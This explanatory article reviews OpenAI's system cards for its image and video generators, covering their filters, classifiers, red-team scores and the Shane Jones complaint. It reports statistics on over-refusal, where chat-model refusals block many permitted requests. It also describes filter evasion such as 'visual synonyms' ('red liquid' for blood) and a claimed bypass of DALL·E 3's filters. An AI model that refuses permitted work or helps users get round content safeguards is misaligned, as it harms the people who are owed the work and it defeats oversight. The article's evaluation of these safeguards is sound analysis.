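# OpenAI's system cards for DALL·E 3, Sora and GPT-4o image generation

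## What are these system cards, and which generators do they cover?

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with most of its major models. Each card describes the risks OpenAI sees in the model, the tests it ran and the safeguards it put into the product. Most of the cards cover language models. A smaller series covers OpenAI's generators, the models that produce images or video: DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, the two Sora video models, the image generation in GPT-4o, and the ChatGPT Images models that came after it.

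The system card descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and describes for users what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. One of the paper's worked examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender.

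That approach suits a model that people use on its own better than a product like DALL·E 2, where what users could generate also depended on the filters around the model and on who had access. OpenAI's document for the April 2022 preview, *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, therefore covered the whole system. Sora also has several parts and rules besides the video model, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). A language model rewrites the user's request before generation, classifiers (models that sort content into allowed and forbidden) check the request and the finished video, lists of blocked words catch some requests outright, and only adults may have an account.

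OpenAI writes these cards about its own products. It chooses the tests, usually writes the test prompts, runs the scoring and decides which results to publish. The involvement of outsiders varies from card to card. For Sora, OpenAI thanks twenty named testers and the firm Scale AI, and notes that taking part does not mean endorsing its release plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions only one specialist, an unnamed bioweapons expert, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions no outside testers. OpenAI is fairly open about some limits of its numbers. In the 2.5 card, for example, it warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to one fixed set of hostile prompts. But readers cannot rerun the test from the card because it includes neither the prompts nor the images.

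OpenAI now hosts the cards on its *Deployment safety* website, where it says it aims to share the technical work it does to make its systems safe. The site lists image and language models together.

### The Preparedness Framework

Many of the cards contain a section on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe harms and setting the safeguards that each level of capability requires. The framework covers harms such as help with weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, which are of a different order from fake or pornographic photographs. OpenAI sorts these harms into tracked categories. In December 2024 the categories were persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By April 2026 they were biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI systems' ability to speed up the development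 of further AI. OpenAI no longer lists persuasion, the only category in which it had seen a possible risk from Sora. The capability level that matters most here is High, at which a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm and needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI can also apply High-level safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that a model has reached that level, as it did for biology with Images 2.5.

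### How the generators make a picture

DALL·E 3 and Sora are diffusion models. A diffusion model begins with something that looks like the static on an untuned television and removes the noise over many steps until a picture is left. It learns to do this from real pictures that its makers have spoiled on purpose. In the textbook version, training takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

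xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t is the step number, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. During training, the network receives the noisy picture, the step number and a caption, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the computer reverses the process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting part of the estimated noise. The user's prompt replaces the training caption and guides each estimate.

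Captions therefore matter a lot. OpenAI generated long, highly descriptive captions for DALL·E 3's training images, a technique it calls recaptioning, and credits the same technique with making Sora follow written instructions more faithfully. A video generator must also keep things consistent over time, so that a person who walks behind a tree comes out the other side as the same person. Sora deals with this by working on many frames at a time. OpenAI compresses each training video into a smaller representation, then cuts that into patches, each covering a small area of the frame over a short stretch of time. Sora uses these patches the way ChatGPT uses tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

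GPT-4o makes images differently. It is an autoregressive model: it produces its output as a sequence of pieces and predicts each piece from the ones before it, which is also how a language model writes a sentence. If the pieces of an image are x₁, x₂ and so on, the model works out

p(image | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, prompt) · …

and draws the pieces one after another. The image generator is also part of the chat model itself. When a user asked ChatGPT for a DALL·E 3 picture, ChatGPT passed a written prompt to a separate model. GPT-4o can draw on the whole conversation, including any photographs in it. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on online images and text jointly, so that it learned how images relate to one another as well as to words.

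OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) attributes several new abilities, and the new risks that come with them, to this "fundamental difference", and lists the transformation of one image into another first. This explanation is a little too simple, because Sora, a diffusion model, could already turn an uploaded photograph into a video. More of the change probably comes from placing the generator inside a chat model, with that model's knowledge and access to the conversation, than from the order in which the image takes shape. In the cards for its later image models, Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI does not name the method they use.

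### The generators and their cards

The dates below are those of the cards, or of the product's release where the card has no date of its own.

| Date | Generator | Card | What the product newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Preview document on risks and limitations | Pictures from text, changes to part of a picture, variations on an existing one |
| 3 October 2023 | DALL·E 3 | System card | Pictures that match the prompt more closely; use within ChatGPT |
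| 9 December 2024 | Sora | System card | Videos of up to 20 seconds from text, images or other videos |
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | Addendum to the GPT-4o card | Transformation of uploaded images, editing by conversation, reliable text in pictures |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2 | System card | Synchronised sound; a separate iPhone app |
| 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT Images 1.5 | Apparently none | Finer editing, smaller and denser text |
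| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | System card | Web search and reasoning before drawing, several images from one prompt |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | System card | Sketches as input, templates, comments placed on an image, shared prompts |
| 4 November 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.6 | System card | Animated GIFs |

The inputs users can provide have changed as much as the quality of the outputs, and the change in inputs may matter more for safety. OpenAI described DALL·E 3 in October 2023 as a system that takes a text prompt and returns a new image. Sora let users upload their own pictures and videos. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) lists tools to extend, remix and blend this material, and a storyboard for specifying what should happen at particular frames. Because uploads can show real people, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers upload material with people in it.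 Sora was open to paying adult subscribers, though not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

GPT-4o made uploads available to far more people. From 25 March 2025 it was the default image generator in ChatGPT for both free users and subscribers, who could upload a photograph and refine the result over several turns of conversation. OpenAI claimed that it could keep track of 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. The system card for its image generation is an addendum to the existing card for GPT-4o as a language model, and it covers only what OpenAI called the "marginal risks", those that image generation added. In April 2025 OpenAI offered the same technology to outside developers as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

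Sora 2 added sound, and OpenAI temporarily tightened its limits on uploads. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes an invitation-only launch that barred all video uploads and restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person. Because harmless visuals can accompany prohibited speech, OpenAI also ran its classifiers on audio transcripts, as well as on comments left in the app.

No system card for ChatGPT Images 1.5 has come to light. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) says the release came during a "code red" at OpenAI, which was racing to compete with Google's image models. am730's *OpenAI推出全新影像生成模型ChatGPT Images 同樣可生成文字、速度更快* reported that the new version was four times as fast as the old one and let users add, remove, combine and blend elements of a picture. A footnote in the Images 2.0 card suggests that OpenAI never wrote a card for 1.5, because it links to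 a system card for GPT-4o image generation but only to the launch announcement for 1.5. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI may have described the safeguards elsewhere. In April 2026, OpenAI said that the safety stack of Images 2.0, meaning the filters and refusals around the generator, had the same foundations as that of 1.5. If 1.5 had no card, those foundations had no published description of their own for about four months.

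Images 2.0 added a thinking mode that searches the web, reasons about the request and turns a short prompt into a researched picture. One practical reason for the search, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, is that the model's knowledge ends in December 2025 and it cannot accurately draw people, products or events from after that date without outside information. A generator that can research a subject and set out dense text legibly can also make instructional diagrams, and OpenAI showed diagrams of this kind to its bioweapons expert.

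OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes Sketch, which turns a rough drawing made in ChatGPT into a finished image, and an option to share the prompt behind an image so that other people can run it on their own photographs. Developers received two models, Flare for speed and Sunburst for detailed work. The system card covers the new features only briefly. Its introduction mentions sketches, templates and shared prompts, but its section on new safety challenges repeats almost word for word what OpenAI had written about Images 2.0, that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. The card does not address whether a prompt creates a risk of its own when it spreads from user to user and each adds a photograph of someone. By OpenAI's count, people were by then making more than 3 billion images a week with its models.

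The newest model, Images 2.6, came out on 4 November 2026, as Engadget's *You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT* reported. It makes short looping animations from a prompt or a photograph, and users can save a person, pet or character as a reference for later pictures. OpenAI's safety website lists the model's system card without a date, but the Arabic-language news site Arab 48, in *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), says it accompanied the release. According to Arab 48, OpenAI warns that an animation can break the rules through its movement or the sequence of its frames even when each frame is acceptable on its own, and concedes that such cases remain hard to detect.

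Several of these products are no longer available. OpenAI closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026, five days after it published the Images 2.0 card. It announces the closure, without giving a reason, in a one-line notice above its launch post for the first Sora and in a footnote on its page for the Sora 2 card. Both notices refer to "the Sora product", and neither explains what happened to the developer access that OpenAI had promised for Sora 2. OpenAI seems to have retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 soon afterwards. The website thehuman2ai, a weaker source than OpenAI's own pages, gives the date as 12 May 2026.

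## How do the systems stop a forbidden image or video, and how do the cards measure it?

To keep forbidden pictures out of ChatGPT, OpenAI places several filters between the user's request and the finished image, so a request that gets past one may still fail at the next. Under its rules for GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI generally permits violence in art and fiction but tries to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in certain contexts. A request for a photorealistic picture of a man bleeding to death after a knife attack, for example, could fail at half a dozen points.

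### From the training data to the finished picture

The first safeguard is filtering the training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit material from DALL·E 3's training images, including graphic sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols, so the model had fewer such images to learn from. OpenAI also relaxed the broad filters for sex and violence it had used for DALL·E 2 and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Filtering reduces a model's ability to produce forbidden images but does not eliminate it, and an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content.

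When a request arrives, the language model in ChatGPT reads it and can decline to pass it on. OpenAI describes this refusal as a "first line of defense" for GPT-4o image generation. Refusing at this stage takes little computation because the system never generates the image, and the chat model can use the rest of the conversation to judge the request.

With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT also rewrote the requests it accepted. OpenAI used the rewriting to add detail and to make prompts follow its rules, for instance by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. ChatGPT would print its rewriting instructions for anyone who asked, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces them. They required ChatGPT to translate every prompt into English and to replace a famous person with a vague description, such as "politician"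 for a president, even if the user had misspelled the name ("Barake Obema" is the example given). OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but The Decoder got the same words from different accounts, so ChatGPT probably did not invent them. Rewriting is a weaker safeguard than a filter because it works only as long as the language model follows its instructions.

OpenAI also used a cruder check for DALL·E 3, blocklists of forbidden words in several categories. It drew these from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the behaviour of early users. A user who wants an image of a stabbing victim can get around a blocklist by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. Such "visual synonyms" worked on early versions of DALL·E 3, and OpenAI took this as evidence that prompt checks need other checks to back them up.

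Input blocking uses classifiers instead of a blocklist's fixed words. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran them on the messages between ChatGPT and the user. GPT-4o accepted uploaded pictures, so OpenAI ran image classifiers on the input as well. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes two checks before generation. Safety classifiers screen the request, and then a larger "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and images sent to the generator. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a language model for the first check too. It also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to catch malicious edits, because a portrait of a colleague and the words "add some bruises" can each look harmless alone.

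Some of the protection is built into the generator. If DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual content flagged a finished picture, the system submitted the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the removal of noise away from the flagged content. OpenAI found that this could "nudge" borderline cases towards an acceptable picture, where a plain filter would have returned nothing. For a similar purpose, OpenAI trained the model in Images 2.0's thinking mode to turn a hostile request into a safe one, so a user who asked for a dying man might receive a picture of a street with police tape across it.

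Output blocking, which checks the finished picture, has changed more than any other part of the safety stack. DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual content used CLIP, an existing OpenAI model, to convert a picture into a list of numbers describing what is in it. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained a small second model to turn those numbers into a single safety score. A single-purpose classifier like this is fast, but a single score is poorly suited to a rule with exceptions.

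The rules for GPT-4o had many exceptions. For example, users could generate a hateful symbol in a critical or educational picture, but not in one that clearly praised an extremist cause. OpenAI placed a reasoning monitor after the generator. It trained this model, which takes in both text and images, specifically to reason about its content policies. It also kept dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the GPT-4o stack, the monitor appears only at the output. By Images 2.0, it also examined the generator's inputs. A monitor that can weigh context ought to suit such rules better than a score, but none of these cards compares the two methods on the same pictures, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

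For each Sora 2 video, OpenAI's output check scanned frames, audio transcripts and a written description of the scene. Images 2.6 has separate controls for animated GIFs, and Arab 48 reports that some are stricter than the limits on still pictures.

An image or video that passes every automatic check can still reach a human reviewer later. Sora 2's users could report videos, and OpenAI combined automated detection with human review to find patterns of misuse. It removed material and gave the people it penalised a chance to respond. Some abuse is hard to find without user reports or human review. OpenAI concedes, for example, that someone could use GPT-4o to bully a person with a picture whose meaning only the victim would recognise. The Images 2.0 card mentions human reviewers in connection with biological misuse, where users who make repeated attempts can lose their accounts.

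### What the scores mean

A filter can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss something forbidden or block something permitted. Engineers usually describe its performance with two fractions:

recall = forbidden items caught ÷ all forbidden items

precision = forbidden items caught ÷ all items flagged

Recall alone is not enough to judge a filter, because a filter that blocks everything, including permitted requests, has perfect recall. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4o image generation and Sora 2 report two related scores. The not_unsafe score measures how often the system avoids forbidden output, and not_overrefuse measures how often it lets permitted requests through. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

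For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tested each risk area separately, with prompts from an early trial or from GPT-4. For GPT-4o, it ran three tests of the whole stack. For the first, OpenAI hired outside red teamers, people who try to make a system produce forbidden output, and let them use any method they chose. It then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran the stack on them again. For the second, it generated thousands of artificial conversations from its written policies, some with uploaded images. The third used written prompts meant to reflect real use. OpenAI scored each set twice, once with input and output blocking alone and once with chat-model refusals added.

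| Test of GPT-4o image generation | not_unsafe, blocking only | not_unsafe, with chat-model refusals | not_overrefuse, blocking only | not_overrefuse, with chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human data, chat-model refusals cut unsafe results from 45 in 1,000 to 29 but raised wrongly refused requests from 59 in 1,000 to 144. The tradeoff was worse in the automated test, with 6 fewer unsafe results and 69 more wrong refusals per 1,000. Whether the refusals are worth it depends on how bad the pictures they prevented were, and a simple count gives the same weight to a mildly gory cartoon and a degrading fake photograph.

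Wrongful refusals increased most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where the line between forbidden and permitted is hard to draw. On 1,266 human-made examples, the chat model raised not_unsafe from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered not_overrefuse from 0.917 to 0.795. About one permitted request in five failed, though OpenAI says it wanted to be more permissive in this area than it had been with DALL·E.

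The human and automated tests gave fairly similar results, which OpenAI takes as further reason to trust that its policies work consistently. But both tests use fixed sets of conversations, so they don't show what happens when a person whose trick fails tries another. The artificial conversations in the automated tests are also unlikely to reveal a danger that the policies overlook, because OpenAI derived them from those policies.

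In the third row, which covers realistic prompts, the chat model made almost no difference, and the system hardly ever refused a permitted request. Oddly, the unsafe rate, around 7%, was higher than under deliberate attack. OpenAI does not explain this, and it does not give the number of prompts or the mix of forbidden and permitted ones. The set included examples from across the safety categories, so the 7% is not an estimate of the share of all ChatGPT pictures that break the rules.

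Some scores are also hard to interpret as plain fractions. In the category of instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI lists 25 human-made examples and a not_unsafe score of 0.999, but a simple share of 25 examples can only be 1, 0.96, 0.92 and so on. The 0.999 may be an average of finer scores from the automated grader, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the card.

### Sora 2: testing the filters without the refusals

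If a model refuses a hostile prompt, the filters behind it have no output to check, so the test reveals little about them. For Sora 2, OpenAI therefore ran thousands of red-team prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which does not refuse. OpenAI graded the resulting videos, then measured how well the production filters separated the unsafe ones from the harmless ones.

For self-harm, the filters blocked 99.70% of the unsafe videos and let through 94.60% of the permitted ones. For violence and gore, they blocked 95.10% and let through 97.00%. For extremism and hate, the figures were 96.82% and 99.11%. OpenAI seems to have accepted more false alarms about self-harm in order to miss almost nothing, and to have been more lenient with violence, which is common in legitimate films. The card doesn't give counts for the separate categories, so a reader cannot tell how precise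 these percentages are.

The model in the test did not refuse, so these figures are a demanding measure of the filters. They do not account for how likely the released model was to produce the forbidden video. For Sora 2, OpenAI defines not_unsafe as recall, the share of unsafe videos that the filters block. For GPT-4o, it appears to be the share of all test conversations that end without forbidden output, including those in which the generator never drew anything forbidden. The second definition gives the same filters a higher score, so Sora 2's 95.10% for violence is not necessarily worse than GPT-4o's 0.952 for violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

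### Images 2.0: 685 bad pictures and what caught them

The Images 2.0 card is the easiest to check by hand because OpenAI published the counts. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images across all its safety categories and generated one image from each. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. OpenAI then measured which of the 685 would have been caught by its filters, which consist of a prompt layer that checks the request and an image layer that checks the picture.

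| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by either layer (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, the image layer caught 598 of the 685. The prompt layer alone would have caught 529, including 60 that the image layer missed, so using both reduced the number missed from 87 to 27. If the two layers had made their mistakes independently, about 20 pictures would have slipped past both. The actual number is a little higher because some requests are hard for both layers.

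Thinking mode looks worse on recall and about the same on the result that matters to the person looking at the screen. The two are connected by a simple product:

share of images that are unsafe and shown = share that break the rules × (1 − recall)

For instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%. For thinking mode it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%. The filters missed a larger fraction of the bad pictures in thinking mode, but there were far fewer of them, which OpenAI attributes to the training that turns hostile requests into safe ones.

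Recall falls most at the prompt layer, which caught 77.2% of the forbidden pictures in instant mode and 47.8% in thinking mode. A plausible reason is that the thinking model handles the blatant requests itself, so the forbidden pictures that remain come from prompts that look innocent. If so, the lower recall reflects harder cases more than weaker filters. Thinking mode still depends more on the generator's own behaviour, and the filters might not make up the difference if someone found a way to switch that behaviour off.

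Thinking mode has more images in the table because its first run produced too few violations to measure recall properly, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again. The 464 violations therefore probably include several attempts at the same request, and they carry less information than 464 separate cases would.

The test has no counterpart to not_overrefuse. Every prompt in it was meant to produce a forbidden picture, so a stack that blocked every request would score 100%. OpenAI reported both how often the filters blocked forbidden content and how often they allowed legitimate requests for GPT-4o and Sora 2, but not for Images 2.0 or 2.5 as a whole, so readers of those cards can't tell whether the filters improved by blocking more legitimate requests.

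### Images 2.5 and 2.6: comparisons that hold only within a card

For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the results of each hostile prompt into three categories: safe pictures, blocks, and unsafe pictures shown to the user. It tested both versions of the model and retested Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
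| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of the test images in its own card and 1.64% here, nearly twice the rate. OpenAI does not explain the difference or say how many prompts the new test used. The new test's rounded percentages fit the old total of 3,112, as well as a few other totals. If the total was 3,112, Images 2.0 let through 51 unsafe images, up from 27 in the earlier test, and the increase is probably too large to be chance alone. The prompts, the grader or the filter configuration may have changed between April and September.

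Whatever the cause, figures from different cards cannot be compared. Sunburst did better than the earlier model in the only test run on both, but comparing its 1.09% with the 0.87% in the earlier card would suggest that it was less safe.

Even that improvement is uncertain, because none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, overall or in any policy area. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which suits two models given the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which their outcomes differed. To take invented numbers, suppose 12 prompts produced an unsafe picture only with the old model and 5 only with the new one. If the models were equally safe, each of these 17 prompts would be like a coin toss. Seventeen tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit, so the difference could be due to luck.

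The differences that did pass were in the other two columns. Both versions of Images 2.5 produced more safe pictures than Images 2.0, and the filters blocked fewer requests. The clearest change is in what the generator draws in response to a hostile prompt. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without correcting for their number, so about three would pass by chance even if nothing had changed. Twelve passed, but many of these come in pairs, because more safe pictures usually means fewer blocked requests.

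Some of the samples in the breakdown by policy area must be small. For extremism, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new versions. The percentages in that row are all consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement is one picture. The highest rates were for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, against 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI correctly notes that such small regressions are not statistically significant, and the same is true of the small improvements elsewhere in the table.

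Arab 48 reports that OpenAI tested Images 2.6 with 3,077 difficult prompts, and that the filters failed to stop an unsafe picture in 1.72% of cases for Sunburst (about 53 pictures) and 2.14% for Flare (about 66). These rates are higher than the 1.09% and 1.41% in the Images 2.5 card, but the same warning applies. OpenAI compared the new versions directly with their predecessors and found no statistically significant difference overall. Arab 48 does not give Images 2.5's scores in the new test or a separate score for animations.

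### The graders, and the distance from real traffic

Software does most of the grading. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran output classifiers on the rewritten prompt or the finished picture. For GPT-4o, it used what it calls an autograder. For Images 2.0, it gave the grader extra computing effort to reason about each picture and took the consensus of 10 judgements. Repeating the judgement removes much of the random error, but not errors that all 10 judgements share.

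In the Images 2.0 test, OpenAI counts a picture as a safe output if the filters catch it or the grader does not flag it, so a forbidden picture that both miss counts as a success. The risk is greatest if the filters and the grader are similar, because they may share blind spots. OpenAI does not identify the grader or report how often human reviewers agree with it. OpenAI also writes that it has moved from matching pictures against a list of categories towards judging the real harm an image could do. This is sensible, but it can change what counts as a violation.

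None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI states in the Images 2.0 card that its prompts were designed to provoke violations and do not represent what users normally ask for. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). To estimate how many of these are unsafe, one would need to know how often users send prompts as hostile as the test prompts, which OpenAI does not publish. Sunburst's 1.72% would mean about 69,000 unsafe pictures a week if one picture in 1,000 came from such a prompt, and about 69 if one in a million did.

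OpenAI has released data from actual use before. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, it examined more than 100,000 requests and found that fewer than 2.6% had produced a picture containing a public figure. In response, it extended its refusals and blocklists and added an output filter.

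## What do the cards say about sexual content?

OpenAI's fullest account of sexual content is in the DALL·E 3 card, which uses "racy" for anything that could contain nudity or sexual material. Some users asked for such pictures, but much of OpenAI's work went into addressing cases where users asked for something innocent and got a suggestive picture.

OpenAI gives two possible reasons why DALL·E 2's broad training-data filters removed so many pictures of women. Public collections of images may contain more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and the filter may have learned to associate women with sexual content. A model trained on the remaining pictures generates women less often because fewer of those pictures show them. Loosening the filters for DALL·E 3 reduced that bias and left OpenAI with more training data. It probably also let more mildly suggestive pictures through, though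 OpenAI does not report how many.

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes sexualised people in response to requests for ordinary scenes, such as someone eating outdoors. This happened with both men and women but was most noticeable with women. OpenAI cites earlier research that found that models trained on both images and text tend to sexualise girls and women. A short request leaves clothing, posture and camera angle open, and the model fills them in from patterns in its training pictures. Checking the prompt doesn't catch this problem because the prompt is harmless, so OpenAI had to check the picture.

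### Training the classifier

One of the main difficulties with the CLIP-based classifier was finding enough correctly labelled pictures to train it on.

OpenAI first labeled the classifier's training pictures by running users' prompts through a text moderation tool and giving each picture the same safe or unsafe label as its prompt. But a flagged prompt could still produce a harmless picture, so some of the labels were wrong.

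Because checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, OpenAI used a Microsoft image-analysis tool that scores how likely a picture is to be racy, based on the image itself. OpenAI found the tool's yes-or-no classification unreliable for its purposes, so it set its own cut-off for the score. To choose the cut-off, it ranked the pictures in each category by score, sampled 1,024 of them evenly and checked those by hand. It then relabelled the dataset using that cut-off.

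The classifier still tended to miss pictures that were harmless except for one small area. To fix this, OpenAI made artificial examples from 100,000 pictures that an existing classifier had scored as clearly racy and 100,000 it had scored as clearly harmless. In each harmless picture, OpenAI replaced a random region, 20% of the area, with a racy picture. A classifier trained only on these might have learned to detect pasted rectangles, so OpenAI also made a second copy of each harmless picture with another harmless picture pasted in the same place. The two copies differed only in what the patch showed, so the classifier had to use the patch's content to tell them apart.

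For the last improvement, which did not involve training, OpenAI ran the classifier on three crops of each picture and kept the highest score. The classifier had previously scored only a square from the middle, which cuts off the ends of a wide or tall picture.

The table shows the results at each stage. The counts in brackets are arithmetic from OpenAI's percentages.

| Stage | Racy pictures found, 64 hard cases | Racy pictures found, early-trial set | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged, separate set |
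|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from prompts | 1.6% (1) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 10.9% (7) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's tool | 37.5% (24) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 48.4% (31) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures added | 64.1% (41) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three crops instead of one | 78.1% (50) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

OpenAI highlights the effect of the cut-and-paste pictures on the hard cases, many of which contain small offensive areas. The cut-and-paste pictures account for 10 of the 49 additional pictures found, the three crops for 9, and cleaner labels and more clean data together for 24. Cleaning the labels also reduced false alarms the most.

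All 64 hard cases are racy, so they can't be used to measure how often the final classifier would flag similar but harmless pictures. Using three crops should increase false alarms, because the highest of three scores can't be lower than the middle crop's score. Yet the false-alarm rate stayed at exactly 10.4%. This may be because the pictures used to measure it were square, which would make the three crops identical. If so, OpenAI did not measure how the change affects false alarms on wide pictures.

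### Steering the picture instead of blocking it

When DALL·E 3 redrew a flagged picture, the classifier steered the second attempt. OpenAI based this step on classifier guidance, a technique Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol described in 2021.

The textbook form adjusts the diffusion model's estimate of the noise at each step:

ε′ = ε − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(acceptable | xₜ)

Here ε is the model's estimate, xₜ is the noisy picture, and aₜ is the same quantity as in the training formula. The classifier supplies p, the probability that the picture is acceptable. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the picture raise p fastest, and s sets how strongly the gradient changes the estimate. The system removes ε′ instead of ε, so each step moves the picture towards one the classifier rates as acceptable while still following the prompt.

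OpenAI calls its version "bespoke" and does not give its formula or strength. In the standard method, the classifier trains on noisy images because it has to judge unfinished ones. OpenAI does not explain how it adapted a classifier built for finished images.

The rate of unintended racy pictures "dropped to 0.7%" in the released version, on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the drop was large or could be due to chance. The figure also covers the whole released system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of classifier guidance. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the thresholds to control the problem without making the pictures worse.

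### Shane Jones's complaint

Microsoft also offered DALL·E 3 in its own product, Copilot Designer, with different safeguards. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported a vulnerability that he said let him bypass some of DALL·E 3's content filters. According to GeekWire, he told Microsoft on 1 December, and Microsoft directed him to OpenAI. He sent OpenAI the details on 9 December. When he got no reply, he published an open letter on 14 December urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He took the letter down after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded it. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general.

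OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated the report immediately and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". Microsoft gave a similar answer about its own products. Jones had written in the open letter that the vulnerability let him create disturbing, violent images and was still unfixed. Neither company released test results that would let an outsider decide between these conflicting accounts.

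In a later complaint to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) said that DALL·E 3 still tended to sexualise women when the prompt was harmless. He quoted the system card's description of the problem and reported that Copilot Designer had added women in underwear to pictures on unrelated subjects. He also linked to more than 200 pictures, in several categories, that concerned him.

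The passage he quoted describes an early version of DALL·E 3, so it does not show that the released model had the problem. OpenAI claimed in the same card to have reduced it before release. His pictures are better evidence that some of the problem remained, at least in Microsoft's product. They don't show how often it occurred, because he did not report how many pictures he generated in total.

O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that Jones saw DALL·E 3 as the core of the problem but said ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the faults in Copilot Designer. OpenAI's 0.7% figure and Jones's pictures can both be accurate, since they come from different systems built on the same model. OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT were therefore little guide to what Microsoft's customers would see.

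While Jones was pursuing his complaint, sexually explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread online. GeekWire recounts that 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said the origin was unclear but strengthened its safeguards. Jones called this an example of the abuse he had worried about, though the case does not establish that DALL·E 3 made the pictures.

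### From racy pictures to pictures of real people

The Swift pictures were harmful because they showed a real woman who had not agreed to them. A classifier that measures how sexual a picture is cannot detect whether she agreed. The DALL·E 3 card treats sexual content mainly as a property of the picture and mentions consent only when discussing public figures. That was easier to justify for a product that accepted only text. Once users could upload photographs, the same picture of a woman in a swimsuit could be an ordinary holiday photo or harassment.

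By December 2024, OpenAI had listed non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent) among the emerging risks of video generation. Its classifiers were stricter with uploaded images than with text prompts, and after testing Sora, the company tightened the checks on uploads that included people.

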